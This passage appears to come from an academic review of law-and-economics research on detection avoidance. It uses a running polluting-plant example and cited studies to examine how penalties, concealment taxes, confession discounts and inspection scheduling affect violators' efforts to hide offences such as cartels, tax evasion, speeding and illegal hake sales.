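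The exponential formula lies exactly on the boundary. With p0 = 0.5 and c = 10, the plant emits 5 excess tonnes at a penalty of 20 per tonne, and the detection probability is 10 per cent. Doubling the penalty halves the probability, so the plant still emits 5 excess tonnes but spends more on concealment. When the penalty reaches about 49 per tonne, compliance becomes the better option and excess emissions drop from 5 tonnes to zero. If the plant could not conceal its emissions, a penalty of 20 per tonne would limit it to 1 excess tonne.

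Violation can grow only if the last percentage points of detection probability cost less to remove than this formula allows. Suppose instead that lowering the probability by z costs 100z², so that removing 10 points costs 1 and removing 40 costs 16, whatever probability remains. At a penalty of 10 per tonne, the plant emits 4.7 tonnes and faces a detection probability of 27 per cent. At 16 per tonne, it hides so much that the probability falls to 6 per cent, and it emits 5.6 tonnes. Its net gain still falls, from 16.3 to 11.1, as the envelope argument requires. With this cost function, a larger penalty increases emissions once concealment has removed more than half the original detection probability.

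A fixed charge can have the same effect with much less concealment. Under the exponential formula with a penalty of 20 per tonne, adding a fixed charge of 50 for any violation gives the plant another reason to hide, and the detection probability drops from 10 to about 6.4 per cent. The charge doesn't raise the penalty for an extra tonne, so the expected penalty on that tonne falls, and emissions rise from 5 tonnes to about 5.4. The requirement that concealment respond more than in proportion therefore applies to penalties that scale with the violation. When a regulator raises only the fixed charge, any increase in concealment is enough to raise emissions, provided the plant still violates.

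Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, find the same ambiguity in a more general analysis. When offenders can avoid detection, more punishment or more enforcement may increase crime rather than reduce it. Raising the *opportunity cost* of crime, the value of the lawful alternative the offender gives up, reduces both crime and avoidance. They mention subsidies for legal alternatives and training programmes. For the plant with a penalty of 100 and c = 10, a subsidy of 4 towards clean equipment would cut the gain from violating to 26, just below the cost of 26.1, so the plant would comply and stop hiding. However, the regulator cannot easily confine the subsidy to plants that would otherwise have violated, so it has to pay the others as well.

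### Cartels that raise their prices

The most detailed application is to price-fixing. In *When tougher antitrust enforcement leads to higher overcharge*, Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013) model a cartel that jointly chooses its overcharge (how far its price exceeds the competitive price) and its spending on hiding the agreement. The authority runs a leniency programme, under which a firm that reports the cartel pays a reduced fine. If the authority detects the cartel, it fines the members, takes back that period's illegal profit and ends the collusion.

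The cartel survives only if each member expects to gain at least as much by staying silent as by reporting. A higher fine makes silence riskier without changing the reward for reporting, so the cartel spends more on concealment until silence is worthwhile again. Concealment lowers the chance of detection, which makes the cartel more likely to keep the profit from a high price, so it raises the overcharge.

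This result depends on two conditions. First, the fine has to rise by the same amount whatever the overcharge, as with the plant's fixed charge. If the fine instead rises more steeply with the overcharge, the cartel lowers its price. Second, the threat of a member reporting has to be what limits the cartel. Without a leniency programme, a member is mainly tempted to undercut the others and take their customers, and this temptation grows with the overcharge. A higher fine then always lowers the overcharge, because the cartel has to make cheating less attractive. The perverse effect is also less likely if firms keep the illegal profit after detection, because a high overcharge then makes it more tempting to take the money and report.

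Jensen and colleagues worry that actual fines have risen in the wrong way. US sentencing guidelines start from 20 per cent of the commerce affected and the European Union caps fines at 10 per cent of a company's turnover, but neither figure depends directly on how much the cartel overcharged. Their model is therefore relevant to policy, though they do not test whether overcharges rose after fines did.

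### Are the largest fines still best?

Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that Becker's case for rare inspections and very large fines may fail when offenders can spend resources on avoiding detection. A fine only transfers money, but the lawyers, false records and hidden pipes it prompts use up resources, so the best fine may be lower than the largest one possible.

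Malik also found that these costs give the authorities a reason to screen people when deterring every offence is not desirable. A plant that would gain 100 from violating may show why. At a penalty of 400, with p0 = 0.5 and c = 10, it violates anyway and spends 30 on hiding. At a penalty of 20, it would violate and spend nothing on hiding. The heavier fine only makes this plant waste money, but it would make a plant with a gain of 30 comply, so a regulator that could tell the two apart would treat them differently.

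The argument against large fines depends on the kind of concealment available. In the exponential model, the amount of hiding depends only on p0F. An inspector can therefore cut p0 to a tenth and multiply F by ten, making a tenth as many visits without changing how much the plant hides or violates. A hidden pipe fits this model because it reduces the chance of detection at every visit and costs the same however many visits there are.

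Suppose instead that the plant cleans up each time an inspector arrives, at a cost of 40 a visit, and that the clean-up hides everything. If the inspector always comes and the penalty is 100, hiding costs 40 and open violation costs 50 in expected penalties. Both exceed the gain of 30, so the plant complies. If the inspector comes one time in ten and the penalty is 1,000, the expected penalty is still 50, but hiding costs only 4 on average, so the plant violates and hides it. The plant needs some notice of the visit to do this. Consistent with this example, *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* concludes that the best fine is the maximum when inspections are unannounced, but may be lower when they are announced.

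Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, finds that the maximum fine is always socially efficient, as Becker advised, if offenders' avoidance responds more to the frequency of sanctions than to their severity. An inspector who replaces frequent penalties with severe ones then reduces both concealment and the cost of inspection. In the exponential model, the plant responds equally to frequency and severity, so the only saving is on inspection. In Langlais's analysis, tougher policies lead to fewer arrests, even though offenders may commit more crimes. The number of crimes may still be closer to the social ideal, which is above zero if some offences bring more benefit than harm, and the best available policy may deter too much.

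Whether the maximum penalty is optimal also depends on the kind of concealment and punishment. In *Too much or not enough crimes?*, Langlais (2007) considered offenders who protect their illegal gains in case of arrest, for instance by putting money out of reach, and found that a fine below the maximum is never optimal. In *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, Tabbach (2010) showed that the avoidance argument against maximum penalties works only for fines. If imprisonment is the sole punishment, the maximum term is still best. Prison is expensive, so an offender who spends money to stay out of it also saves the public some of that expense.

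Given Malik's result, a regulator can presume neither that the largest fine is best nor that a smaller one is. To choose, the regulator would need to know whether hiding costs less when inspections are rare, and how many violators would be undeterred by even the largest fine they could pay.

### Making concealment less productive

Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, shifted the argument from the size of fines to the design of investigations. He starts from the premise that a sanction discourages a violation but encourages those who still commit it to spend more on avoiding detection. Economists had carefully counted government spending on detection but largely ignored violators' spending on defeating it, though both use up resources that could have produced something else.

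Sanchirico objects that punishing the cover-up as well gives people a reason to cover up the cover-up, and so on without end. He would keep such penalties, but he thinks they work less well against concealment than against other offences. He would put more effort into reducing the *productivity* of concealment, meaning how far each dollar spent on it lowers the chance of detection. Investigators can deny a witness notes and other memory aids, which makes an invented story harder to keep consistent. They can also offer employees separate deals in exchange for evidence. An employee told to shred documents then has a reason to keep copies, so the firm can no longer be sure that shredding works.

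Sanchirico warns that making concealment harder may lead violators to try harder and waste more. In the plant model, at a penalty of 100, raising c from 10 to 12 lifts the detection probability from 10 to 12 per cent, but it also raises the plant's spending on concealment from 16.1 to 17.1. The plant had already hidden most of its risk, and at that level of spending another dollar now buys slightly more protection than before. To reduce the waste, the inspector has to make the next dollar buy less protection or raise c far enough (to about 12.6) that the plant stops violating. The increase to 12 still helps, because it raises the chance of catching the plant and deters others with smaller gains.

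### A contest between taxpayer and tax agency

In the plant model, only the evader works to change the detection rate. In *Catch Laffer If You Can* (Distefano and Reito, 2025), both sides do. A taxpayer has an income that the tax agency cannot see, and declares either all of it or none. If the taxpayer hides the income, the chance of detection depends on how hard the taxpayer works to conceal it, how hard the agency works to detect it, and the general efficiency of audits. The penalty is a multiple of the evaded tax.

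As long as evasion is worthwhile, heavier penalties and more efficient audits both lead the taxpayer to conceal more. A revenue-maximising government responds by lowering the tax rate, which reduces the value of hiding. Distefano and Reito prove that the two changes cancel out, so the most the government can collect does not depend on the penalty or on audit efficiency.

In the paper's numerical example, the chance of detection is a(1 − e), where a is the agency's effort and e is the taxpayer's effort to conceal income. Effort costs the taxpayer αe²/2 and the agency βa²/2. If x is the probability that the taxpayer has any income, the maximum net revenue is xα/8. With x = 0.7 and α = 1.5, that is about 13 per cent of the income at stake. A ten per cent rise in α, and so in the cost of concealment, raises revenue by ten per cent, while a rise in the penalty leaves it unchanged.

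The result depends on taxpayers in the model declaring nothing when they evade, so that every euro the government collects comes from someone it has caught. The tax rate and the penalty multiple then affect people only through their product, which is why one can replace the other. This assumption may suit businesses that operate wholly off the books, but it describes employer-reported wages poorly. When Distefano and Reito add taxpayers who are always honest, heavier penalties can even reduce the maximum revenue, because a tax cut intended to discourage hiding also reduces what honest people pay.

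A large enough increase in the penalty can also lead to compliance instead of hiding. In the example, raising the penalty from two to three times the evaded tax creates a range of tax rates at which the taxpayer sometimes reports honestly, and maximum revenue rises from 0.13 to 0.55. The plant model has a similar threshold, below which penalties mainly lead to concealment and above which the plant complies.

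### How much of this has anyone observed?

Most of this literature is theoretical. It is well established that violators conceal their violations, but there is little evidence on how much more they conceal when penalties rise.

Several sources describe concealment without measuring its response to penalties. Heyes (1994) refers to extensive anecdotal evidence that firms in the United States and elsewhere have made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to examine. Jensen and colleagues cite reports of cartel members who used private email accounts and sent encrypted messages on unregistered mobile phones, kept secretaries out of their arrangements and met abroad, often in Switzerland. Some observers believe that these methods became more elaborate as competition enforcement grew tougher. The theory would predict this, but cartels might also have adopted encrypted phones simply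 because they became available.

Sanchirico concedes that systematic evidence on the cost of concealment is scarce, and relies on indirect evidence. Many large firms have policies for destroying documents, and the main expense is getting employees to follow them. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen dismissed some of its shredding staff to save money, and paper about its client Enron piled up. According to the US government, Andersen deleted electronic documents at no less than three times the usual rate after it learned of an official inquiry in 2001. The episode suggests that concealment responds quickly to the threat of detection, but it does not isolate the effect of a larger penalty, because the penalty had not changed.

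Sanchirico also compares the roughly 4,000 staff of the US securities regulator, only about 1,000 of whom work in its enforcement division, with the 12,500 members of one association of criminal defence lawyers. He calls the comparison imprecise. Most of those lawyers' clients have nothing to do with securities, and much of their work protects innocent people.

Field studies of crime provide only indirect evidence on this question. Durlauf and Nagin favour police presence over very long prison sentences, as Nagin does in his own review. Concealment could contribute to this pattern if offenders facing longer sentences tried harder to avoid arrest. However, the exponential model does not predict the pattern, because concealment in that model weakens inspection and punishment equally. The studies do not measure how much offenders hide, so they cannot distinguish this explanation from the others.

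Laboratory experiments can test this more directly, because the experimenter sees both the violation and the effort to hide it. Distefano and Reito discuss an experiment by Bayer and Sutter (2009) on a contest between evaders and inspectors, in which the resources wasted rose with the tax rate but not with the penalty rate. The tax result fits the theory, but the penalty result is harder to reconcile with it, since a heavier penalty should also have made hiding more valuable.

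Two other studies that Distefano and Reito cite hint at a threshold. Alm and colleagues (1995) found that fines had no effect on tax compliance when audits were unlikely, but a significant effect when both fines and audit probability were high. In experiments by Cummings and colleagues (2009), more frequent audits increased compliance in South Africa and reduced it in Botswana, while a very large increase in audits led to more honest reporting in both countries. Distefano and Reito interpret such results as a shift from evasion to partial compliance. But Becker's condition would produce a threshold even without concealment, because a fine has no effect on a risk-neutral taxpayer until the expected penalty exceeds the tax saved. Only the drop in compliance in Botswana is hard to explain this way, and it could be due to either hiding or resentment of the audits.

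## Penalties for concealment and discounts for confession

At a penalty of 100, the plant in the running example can violate and hide for a total cost of 26.1. The penalty must rise to about 148 to make the plant comply. A regulator that cannot raise the penalty that far can still discourage hiding by punishing concealment separately or by reducing the penalty for violators who come forward.

### A lower penalty for violating openly

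A thief who wears gloves usually faces the same sentence as one who leaves fingerprints, although the police are less likely to catch him. *Optimal Penalties for Concealment of Crime* (Stanley, 1995) proposed making the penalty depend on concealment. In its model, an inspector who catches a violator can also see how much the violator spent on hiding.

Suppose violators choose to hide their violations under some set of penalties. Stanley leaves the penalties for concealed violations unchanged and lowers the penalty for unconcealed ones until violating openly costs slightly less than violating and hiding it. Violators then stop hiding. Violating costs almost the same as before, so the same people violate, but nobody wastes money on concealment.

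The penalty for a concealed violation stays at 100, and the penalty for an open one drops to 52. An open violation now costs the plant 26 on average, just under the 26.1 for a concealed one. The plant still violates, but it no longer spends 16.1 on hiding. The detection probability returns from 10 to 50 per cent, and the average fine rises from 10 to 26.

US tax law has a rule of this kind. The penalty for underpaying tax through a transaction with no economic substance is 20 per cent of the underpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the transaction on the return, and 40 per cent if not.

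The scheme requires the inspector to recognise concealment after catching the violator. Stanley therefore sorts concealment devices by whether the inspector can recognise them at that point and whether they have lawful uses.

| | Inspector can usually tell that the violator used it | Inspector usually cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| No lawful use | Radar detector: ban or tax it, and raise the penalty for speeding with one | Forged identity document: ban it or make it expensive |
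| Lawful uses | Email encryption: raise the penalty only for criminal use | Soft-soled shoes: keep one penalty for the crime |

Some precautions hide a violation and also reduce its harm. Illegal waste carriers are harder to detect if they use sealed containers, but a penalty for using sealed containers would encourage carriers to use ones that leak. Stanley would instead add a penalty for any harm the waste actually causes.

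### Why punishing concealment can produce more of it

Legislators more often increase the penalty for hiding a violation than reduce the penalty for committing one openly. Sanchirico recounts that after Enron collapsed, the US Congress broadened the definition of obstruction of justice, and in 2003 the federal sentencing commission effectively doubled the sentence for substantially obstructive acts.

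Suppose the regulator adds a surcharge of 20 for concealment, raising the penalty for a concealed violation to 120. The plant pays the surcharge only if the inspector catches the violation, so it has more reason to avoid detection. It buys 1.79 units of concealment instead of 1.61, and the detection probability falls from 10 to 8.3 per cent. Violating now costs 27.9, still less than the gain of 30. A surcharge of 20 per unit of concealment would similarly raise concealment to 1.75 units. A flat surcharge of about 48 would make the plant comply, but so would raising the general penalty by the same amount.

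*Controlling Avoidance* (Tabbach and Nussim, 2008) reaches the same conclusion in a more general analysis. Punishing avoidance after the fact raises both its cost and its benefit, so offenders may do more of it. They may also commit more crime, because crime generally rises with avoidance. A tax on avoidance works better because offenders pay it whether or not they get caught.

A tax of 2 on each unit of concealment affects the plant in the same way as the rise in c from 10 to 12, except that about 2.9 of what the plant spends goes to the state. The resources wasted therefore fall from 16.1 to 14.3. A tax of 3 makes the plant comply.

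Few sellers of concealment would register for such a tax. Tabbach and Nussim suggest making lawyers and accountants liable for helping offenders avoid detection. An accountant who risks a fine for hiding a client's violation will want to be paid for that risk up front, so the client faces something close to a tax.

Practical or constitutional limits prevent the state from taxing or penalising some methods of avoidance, such as a company keeping no incriminating records or a defendant contesting every charge. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment*, also by Nussim and Tabbach (2008), shows that deterring the punishable methods does not necessarily reduce overall avoidance or improve deterrence of the underlying crime. It may even be better to leave some punishable methods unpunished, or to subsidise them.

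Suppose the plant can hide violations by falsifying records at 10 per unit or by keeping no records at 11 per unit. If a heavy penalty rules out falsification, the plant switches to keeping no records, which raises the cost of violating from 26.1 to 27.7. The plant still violates, and no penalty for falsification can add more than this 1.6. A tax on falsification would have the same limit.

The envelope argument also limits this objection. Removing one method of hiding cannot lower the cost of a violation, so any increase in crime must come from larger violations or from a change in the inspector's behavior.

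Courts also have trouble distinguishing concealment from routine disposal of files. Juries convicted Arthur Andersen and the banker Frank Quattrone of obstructing investigations. Quattrone had endorsed a message about cleaning up files. Sanchirico notes that higher courts found the jury instructions faulty in both cases, in Quattrone's case because they did not require jurors to find corrupt intent.

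Tabbach thinks penalties for avoidance should discourage it as little as possible, or even encourage it, because avoidance can save the public some of the cost of prison.

### A penalty that rises as detection becomes harder

Many evaders do not need to conceal a violation, because they can choose one that inspectors are unlikely to notice. Raskolnikov, in *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, argues that taxpayers do this when several kinds of evasion carry the same penalty. A fixed schedule of higher penalties for inconspicuous items would not help, because whether an item is inconspicuous depends on the rest of the return.

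He proposes an additional penalty equal to a fraction of the legitimate deduction, credit or loss on the same line as the false one. A false item is harder to find among large genuine ones, so the penalty rises as detection becomes harder. The tax authority need not estimate the detection probability or prove that the taxpayer meant to hide anything.

For example, two taxpayers each claim a false deduction of 10,000, which saves 3,000 in tax. One has genuine deductions of 10,000 on the same line and a 40 per cent chance of detection. The other has genuine deductions of 190,000 and a 4 per cent chance. If detection costs each the 3,000 plus a 20 per cent penalty, they expect to pay 1,440 and 144 respectively, so both evade. An additional penalty of 40 per cent of the genuine deductions raises these amounts to 3,040 and 3,184, so neither gains by evading.

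The figures are invented, and real detection probabilities would not fall in such exact proportion to the genuine amount. In the example, the second taxpayer would pay an additional 76,000 for evading 3,000, entirely because of lawful deductions. A court might well find that disproportionate, particularly if the false item could have been a mistake. The penalty also does little about a trader who hides cash income and has no large genuine item on the same line. Raskolnikov expects it to work less well for evasion than for avoidance.

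### The price of a confession

An inspector can also make honesty cheaper. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added confession to Becker's model. A violator who confesses pays a fixed amount r, and the inspector does not examine it further. A violator who stays silent faces the usual expected penalty pF, so a risk-neutral violator confesses if

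r ≤ pF

A party violates if its gain exceeds the smaller of r and pF. If the inspector sets r equal to pF, or a little below it to break the tie, violating costs the same as before, so deterrence is unchanged. But the inspector no longer has to visit those who confess.

Suppose 1,000 plants cannot conceal violations, and their gains from violating are spread evenly from 0 to 40. The inspector visits every plant at a cost of 10 per visit, finds half the violations and imposes a penalty of 50 for each one found. The expected penalty is 25, so 375 plants violate. If the inspector instead charges 25 for a confession, the same 375 plants violate and confess. The inspector then visits only the other 625, which saves 3,750, and each violator still pays 25 on average.

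Confession also replaces a gamble with a certain payment, which benefits risk-averse violators. If the penalty for silence includes prison, the threat can deter people while the state imprisons fewer of them. Inspection errors make confession even more valuable, because the inspector needs more inspections to achieve the same deterrence and each confession saves more of them. Uncomfortably, anyone the inspector penalises for staying silent is innocent, because all the violators have confessed.

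Where violations differ in severity, a violator might confess to a minor one to hide a major one. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to impose the maximum penalty for lying, no further penalty for telling the truth, and more inspections on those who admit less. If R is the highest confession price and M the maximum penalty, someone who admits to an act priced at r should face an inspection with probability

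(R − r)/(M − r)

The numerator is the amount a violator saves by admitting to the lesser act, and the denominator is the extra penalty if an inspection reveals the truth. With R = 40 and M = 100, the inspector checks 40 per cent of those who report no violation, 25 per cent of those who admit to an act that carries a penalty of 20, and none of those who admit to the worst act.

The savings from a confession depend on how the inspector works. If police know of a crime and are looking for the culprit, a confession ends the search, and the discount should be larger when they have little evidence. If officers watch a road for speeding, a driver's advance confession saves them almost nothing, because they still have to be there for everyone else. Collecting many small payments can also cost more than the inspections it replaces.

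Kaplow and Shavell thought many actual discounts were too small. The US tax rule on transactions without economic substance illustrates the problem. A taxpayer who is sure that a disclosed claim will be rejected expects to pay 120 per cent of the tax after disclosing, and 140 per cent if caught without disclosing. Disclosure is then worthwhile only if the chance of being caught otherwise exceeds about 86 per cent.

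### Confession when the violator can hide

With a penalty of 100 and a detection probability of 0.5, Kaplow and Shavell's formula gives a confession price of 50. A plant that can conceal its violation won't confess at that price, because violating and hiding costs it only 26.1. To get a confession, the inspector has to charge 26.1 or less, a discount of about 74 per cent instead of 50.

At a price of 26, the plant confesses and keeps a net gain of 4, almost the same as before. It no longer spends 16.1 on hiding, and the inspector saves a visit. Innes's *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (2001) identifies this saving on avoidance as an advantage that earlier work on self-reporting had missed. Innes also finds that the government can sometimes deter offences with less enforcement effort, because those who confess do not try to avoid detection.

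This weakens Malik's case against very large fines. If the penalty for silence rises to 200, hiding costs 33, so the inspector can charge up to 33 for a confession. At a charge of 33, plants that would gain less than that from a violation comply and the rest confess, so the higher penalty doesn't lead to more hiding. Without the confession scheme, each remaining violator would spend 23 on concealment.

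The timing of a discount matters because a plant cannot recover money it has already spent on hiding a violation. Once it has spent 16.1, its remaining expected penalty is only 10, so it will confess only if confessing costs no more than that. An amnesty for old violations may therefore need a discount of 90 per cent, while a standing offer that plants know about before the violation needs only 74 per cent.

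Plants also differ in how well they can hide violations. A plant that cannot hide them faces an expected penalty of 50, so it complies if its gain from violating is 30. If the inspector offers every plant a confession price of 26, this plant will violate, confess and keep 4. A price of 50 would keep it compliant but draw no confessions from the plants that hide well. Stanley's lower penalty for open violations creates the same problem.

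Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, concludes that the best scheme obtains confessions from only some violators, often just those with a high enough risk of being caught. Inspectors therefore still have to find the most skilful concealers.

### What the inspector has to promise

The inspector must keep checking those who stay silent. In the example with 1,000 plants, the 625 that do not confess are all compliant, so visits to them find no violations, and each visit costs 10. An inspector who had not committed to these visits would stop making them, and violators would then stop confessing. A confession scheme therefore needs the same kind of binding inspection rule as inspector leadership, and a budget that keeps funding visits through a long run that finds nothing.

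The inspector also has to limit the further costs that follow a confession, or offer a larger discount to make up for them. If the plant's admission helps its neighbours win damages of 15, confessing at a price of 26 costs the plant 41 in total, so it hides instead. The price would have to fall to about 11 to attract a confession. More frequent inspections in later years have the same effect if the plant expects them to cost it money.

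### Leniency for cartels

In August 1993, the US Department of Justice began granting automatic immunity from criminal prosecution to the first cartel member to confess, if no investigation was already under way. This policy differs from Kaplow and Shavell's scheme because only one member can obtain full immunity, so each member also has to fear that another will confess first.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, examined the department's cartel indictments and similar filings over 20 years that included the change in leniency policy. He could not observe undiscovered cartels, so he inferred leniency's effects from the timing of discoveries. If leniency made detection more likely, discoveries should rise soon after its introduction. If it also discouraged new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level. The filings fitted this pattern, and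 Miller used his model to estimate that leniency raised the detection rate by 62 per cent and lowered the rate of cartel formation by 59 per cent.

These effects are large, but the study compares periods before and after a national change, without a group of similar cartels that the change did not affect. The early rise in discoveries supports the estimate of detection fairly directly. The estimate of formation is less secure, because discoveries would also fall if the surviving cartels had learned to hide better, as they do in Jensen and colleagues' model.

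## Scheduled, random and secret inspections

An inspector who commits to an inspection frequency has to announce it, but can still keep secret the time and place of each visit, and sometimes what inspectors will look for. Evaders also learn by watching. They may comply only where they know inspectors will be, or keep violating the rules and hide it better if they know how inspectors search.

### Announcing where the inspectors are

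Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared setting an exam with policing a road. A teacher can test only part of a subject and the police can watch only part of a road, and both must decide how much to reveal beforehand about what they will check.

Suppose a road is ten miles long and one officer watches one mile of it at a time, catching everyone who speeds there. Drivers gain 10 from speeding on a mile and obey the limit if the expected fine is at least as large as that gain. If the fine is 50 and drivers know only that the officer is somewhere on the road, the expected fine on each mile is 5, so they speed on all ten. If the police announce the officer's position, drivers slow down for that mile and speed on the other nine. Secrecy works better when the fine is 100, because the expected fine on every mile is 10 and drivers obey the limit along the whole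 road, while announcing the officer's position would still slow them on only one mile. With the fine at 50, adding a second officer and keeping both positions secret would also raise the expected fine to 10.

The police can also announce a longer stretch and hide the officer within it. If the fine is 50, an officer hidden somewhere in a five-mile stretch creates an expected fine of 10 on each mile, so drivers obey on all five.

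| Fine | Miles obeyed if the officer could be anywhere | Miles obeyed if the police announce the exact mile | Miles obeyed if the police announce the best stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 50 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated on people who find the desired behaviour burdensome. Students who find learning hard should know exactly what the test requires, because a small chance of a question on a topic would not make them study it.

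### Random crackdowns

The police can divide people into groups, just as they can divide roads. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) imagine 100 citizens, half of whom never offend and half of whom offend unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people and cannot tell the two kinds apart. If they check at random, 50 people offend. Now suppose that half of each kind have brown eyes and half have blue, and the police announce that they will check only the people with brown eyes. Then only the 25 blue-eyed people who are inclined to offend do so. Checking by eye colour halves the number of offenders, even though eye colour is unrelated to the inclination to offend.

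Whether this works depends on how the share of people who violate falls as the detection probability rises. If each further check deters fewer people than the last, the police should treat everyone alike. If light checking deters hardly anyone but heavy checking deters many, they do better by cracking down on some people and checking the rest less. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two levels of checking, whatever the mix of people.

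The lighter level need not be zero, and this is their objection to Lazear's scheme, which leaves part of the subject completely untested. Suppose half the drivers on the ten-mile road gain 10 from speeding on a mile and the other half gain only 2, with one officer and a fine of 50. If the officer could be anywhere, the half with the larger gain speed. If the officer stays within an announced five-mile stretch, everyone obeys there and everyone speeds elsewhere, so half of all driving is still too fast. The best plan is to announce a stretch of 3.75 miles and keep the officer there three quarters of the time. Spreading the remaining quarter over the other 6.25 miles is enough to deter the drivers who gain only 2. The share of driving that is too fast falls to about 31 per cent.

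A crackdown fails if people can easily move out of the group under watch. Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on highways in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where drivers could avoid a monitored section only by taking slow country roads. Slowing down on the highway added about three minutes to their trip. The police announced the section and a six-hour period, but hid the radar machine and did not reveal which direction it covered. They planned the announcements at least a month ahead and rotated them between roads, so the timing did not depend on changes in driving speeds.

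The data cover 2000 to 2003 and about 6.5 million vehicles. On one main highway, an announcement raised a driver's estimated chance of being monitored from under 1 per cent to 20 per cent, and speeding fell by 5 to 15.5 per cent, depending on the statistical model. On the other highway, the chance rose from under 2 per cent to 24 per cent, and speeding fell by 8 to 18.7 per cent. Most speeders kept speeding even though the chance of detection was at least fourteen times as high. Some may not have heard the announcements, although the theory assumes that everyone knows how closely the police are watching.

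The theory also predicts that police with extra resources should put more people under the crackdown without changing the intensity of either level of checking. In Belgium, the limit was the number of tickets the police could process, which more than doubled between 2000 and 2002. Announced checks rose from 66 to 337 a year, while their intensity stayed about the same. Unannounced checks fit the prediction less well, since the estimated chance of meeting one on the second highway rose from 1.1 to 2.4 per cent.

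Drivers' behaviour is visible at both levels of enforcement, so the difference gives an estimate of what more enforcement would achieve. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that 10,000 more tickets would reduce the number of speeders by about 4,000, though their estimates range from under 800 to over 10,000. They could not observe the full relationship between checking and speeding, so the data are consistent with crackdowns being the best policy but do not prove it.

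### Notice and the time it takes to hide

How much an announced visit helps a plant conceal a violation depends on how long the violation takes to hide and how much it costs to keep hidden.

Suppose the plant in the running example gains 30 a month from violating. The inspector visits once a month, and the detection rate and penalty are 0.5 and 100, as before. The plant can hide the violation completely, but this takes three days to set up and costs 2 for each day of preparation or use. With a week's notice, the plant prepares for three days, hides the violation on the day of the visit and pays 8, leaving a net gain of 22. If the visit is a surprise, the plant would have to hide the violation all month at a cost of 60, while violating openly would cost 50 in expected penalties. Both exceed the gain of 30, so the plant complies.

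An inspection with two days' notice would be as effective as one with none, because the plant could not finish hiding in time. An inspector who needs certain staff or records available can therefore give some notice, if it is shorter than the time hiding takes.

Surprise inspections achieve much less when hiding is cheap to maintain. If hiding costs 0.5 a day, the plant can hide all month for 15 and still gain 15, so an unexpected visit finds no more than an expected one.

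Inspectors can also sell advance warning of surprise visits. In the example where hiding costs 2 a day, the plant would pay up to 22 for a week's warning. *Announced vs. surprise inspections with tipping-off* (Dechenaux and Samuel, 2014) analyses the choice between the two kinds of visit when the regulator cannot observe how hard its supervisor works and the firm can spend money to avoid a sanction.

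Advance notice can still be useful when visits are too rare to deter anyone. If the inspector can visit only one plant in ten, the expected penalty is 5 and every plant violates. Telling a tenth of the plants that they will certainly be visited raises their expected penalty to 50, so they comply if they cannot hide their violations. This is worthwhile if they install a filter that keeps working afterwards, but not if they only stop polluting for the day.

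### Illegal fish in Chile

A field experiment in Chile compared predictable inspections with unpredictable ones and measured how evaders responded. Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) worked with the national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, to vary enforcement during the 2015 ban. Vendors sell hake in outdoor markets and move between them in groups called circuits, usually visiting each market twice a week. The fine for selling hake was 200 US dollars, about two weeks' earnings, and inspectors also confiscated the fish.

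The study covered 106 circuits and assigned 83 of them at random to receive inspections. In 39 of these, inspectors followed a consistent weekly schedule. In the other 44, the researchers varied the day of the visit at random. Of the same 83 circuits, 34 received two visits a week and 49 received one. The inspectors did not know they were part of a study.

To see what vendors actually did, the researchers sent 29 trained shoppers to the stalls to try to buy hake. Most were women between 40 and 50, like the markets' usual customers, and nobody told them which markets were under inspection. They asked for hake even when none was on display. The researchers never told the agency which vendors had offered it, so the visits did not act as enforcement.

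The shoppers found that vendors hid their hake sales in two ways. Some kept the fish out of sight, often in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed that they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Selling hake frozen before the ban was also illegal, but inspectors rarely fined vendors for it. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the "frozen" fish was fresh, and stalls with freezers were no more likely to sell "frozen" hake than stalls without them.

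Inspections cut the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points, compared with markets that received neither inspections nor a consumer campaign. When hidden and "frozen" hake are included, the fall is 13 points and is no longer statistically significant. Counting only the fish on display would therefore have overstated the effect.

The table gives the results for all hake, including concealed sales, and the researchers' cost estimates. The first four rows compare different ways of dividing the same inspected circuits.

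| Approach | Fall in stalls selling hake (percentage points) | Cost per fish saved (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable visits | 19.2 | 4.51 |
| Predictable visits | 6.0 | 13.11 |
| One visit a week | 16.2 | 4.13 |
| Two visits a week | 7.0 | 17.79 |
| Consumer campaign | 13 | 4.98 |

The difference between unpredictable and predictable visits is statistically significant (p = 0.036), and the effect of predictable visits alone cannot be distinguished from zero. Inspected vendors tended to sell more hake in the markets and on the weekdays where they had not met an inspector. Unlike the Belgian drivers, they could easily move their violations to another market or day. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because Sernapesca chose which market in a circuit to visit.

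More frequent inspection appeared to backfire, but the difference between one and two visits a week could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the apparent backfire with a model in which vendors learn from each visit. Vendors raise their estimate of how often inspectors come, which discourages selling, but they also learn how inspectors search, which lowers the detection rate once vendors start hiding.

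Suppose a vendor's initial belief is equivalent to having seen inspectors on one of 20 market days, and she then sees them on five of the next ten. Her estimate of how often they visit rises from 1/20 to 6/30, or from 5 to 20 per cent. If she sells openly, her expected fine rises from 10 dollars to 40. But if she has learned to hide the fish so that inspectors miss it 70 per cent of the time, her expected fine is only 12 dollars, plus the cost of hiding.

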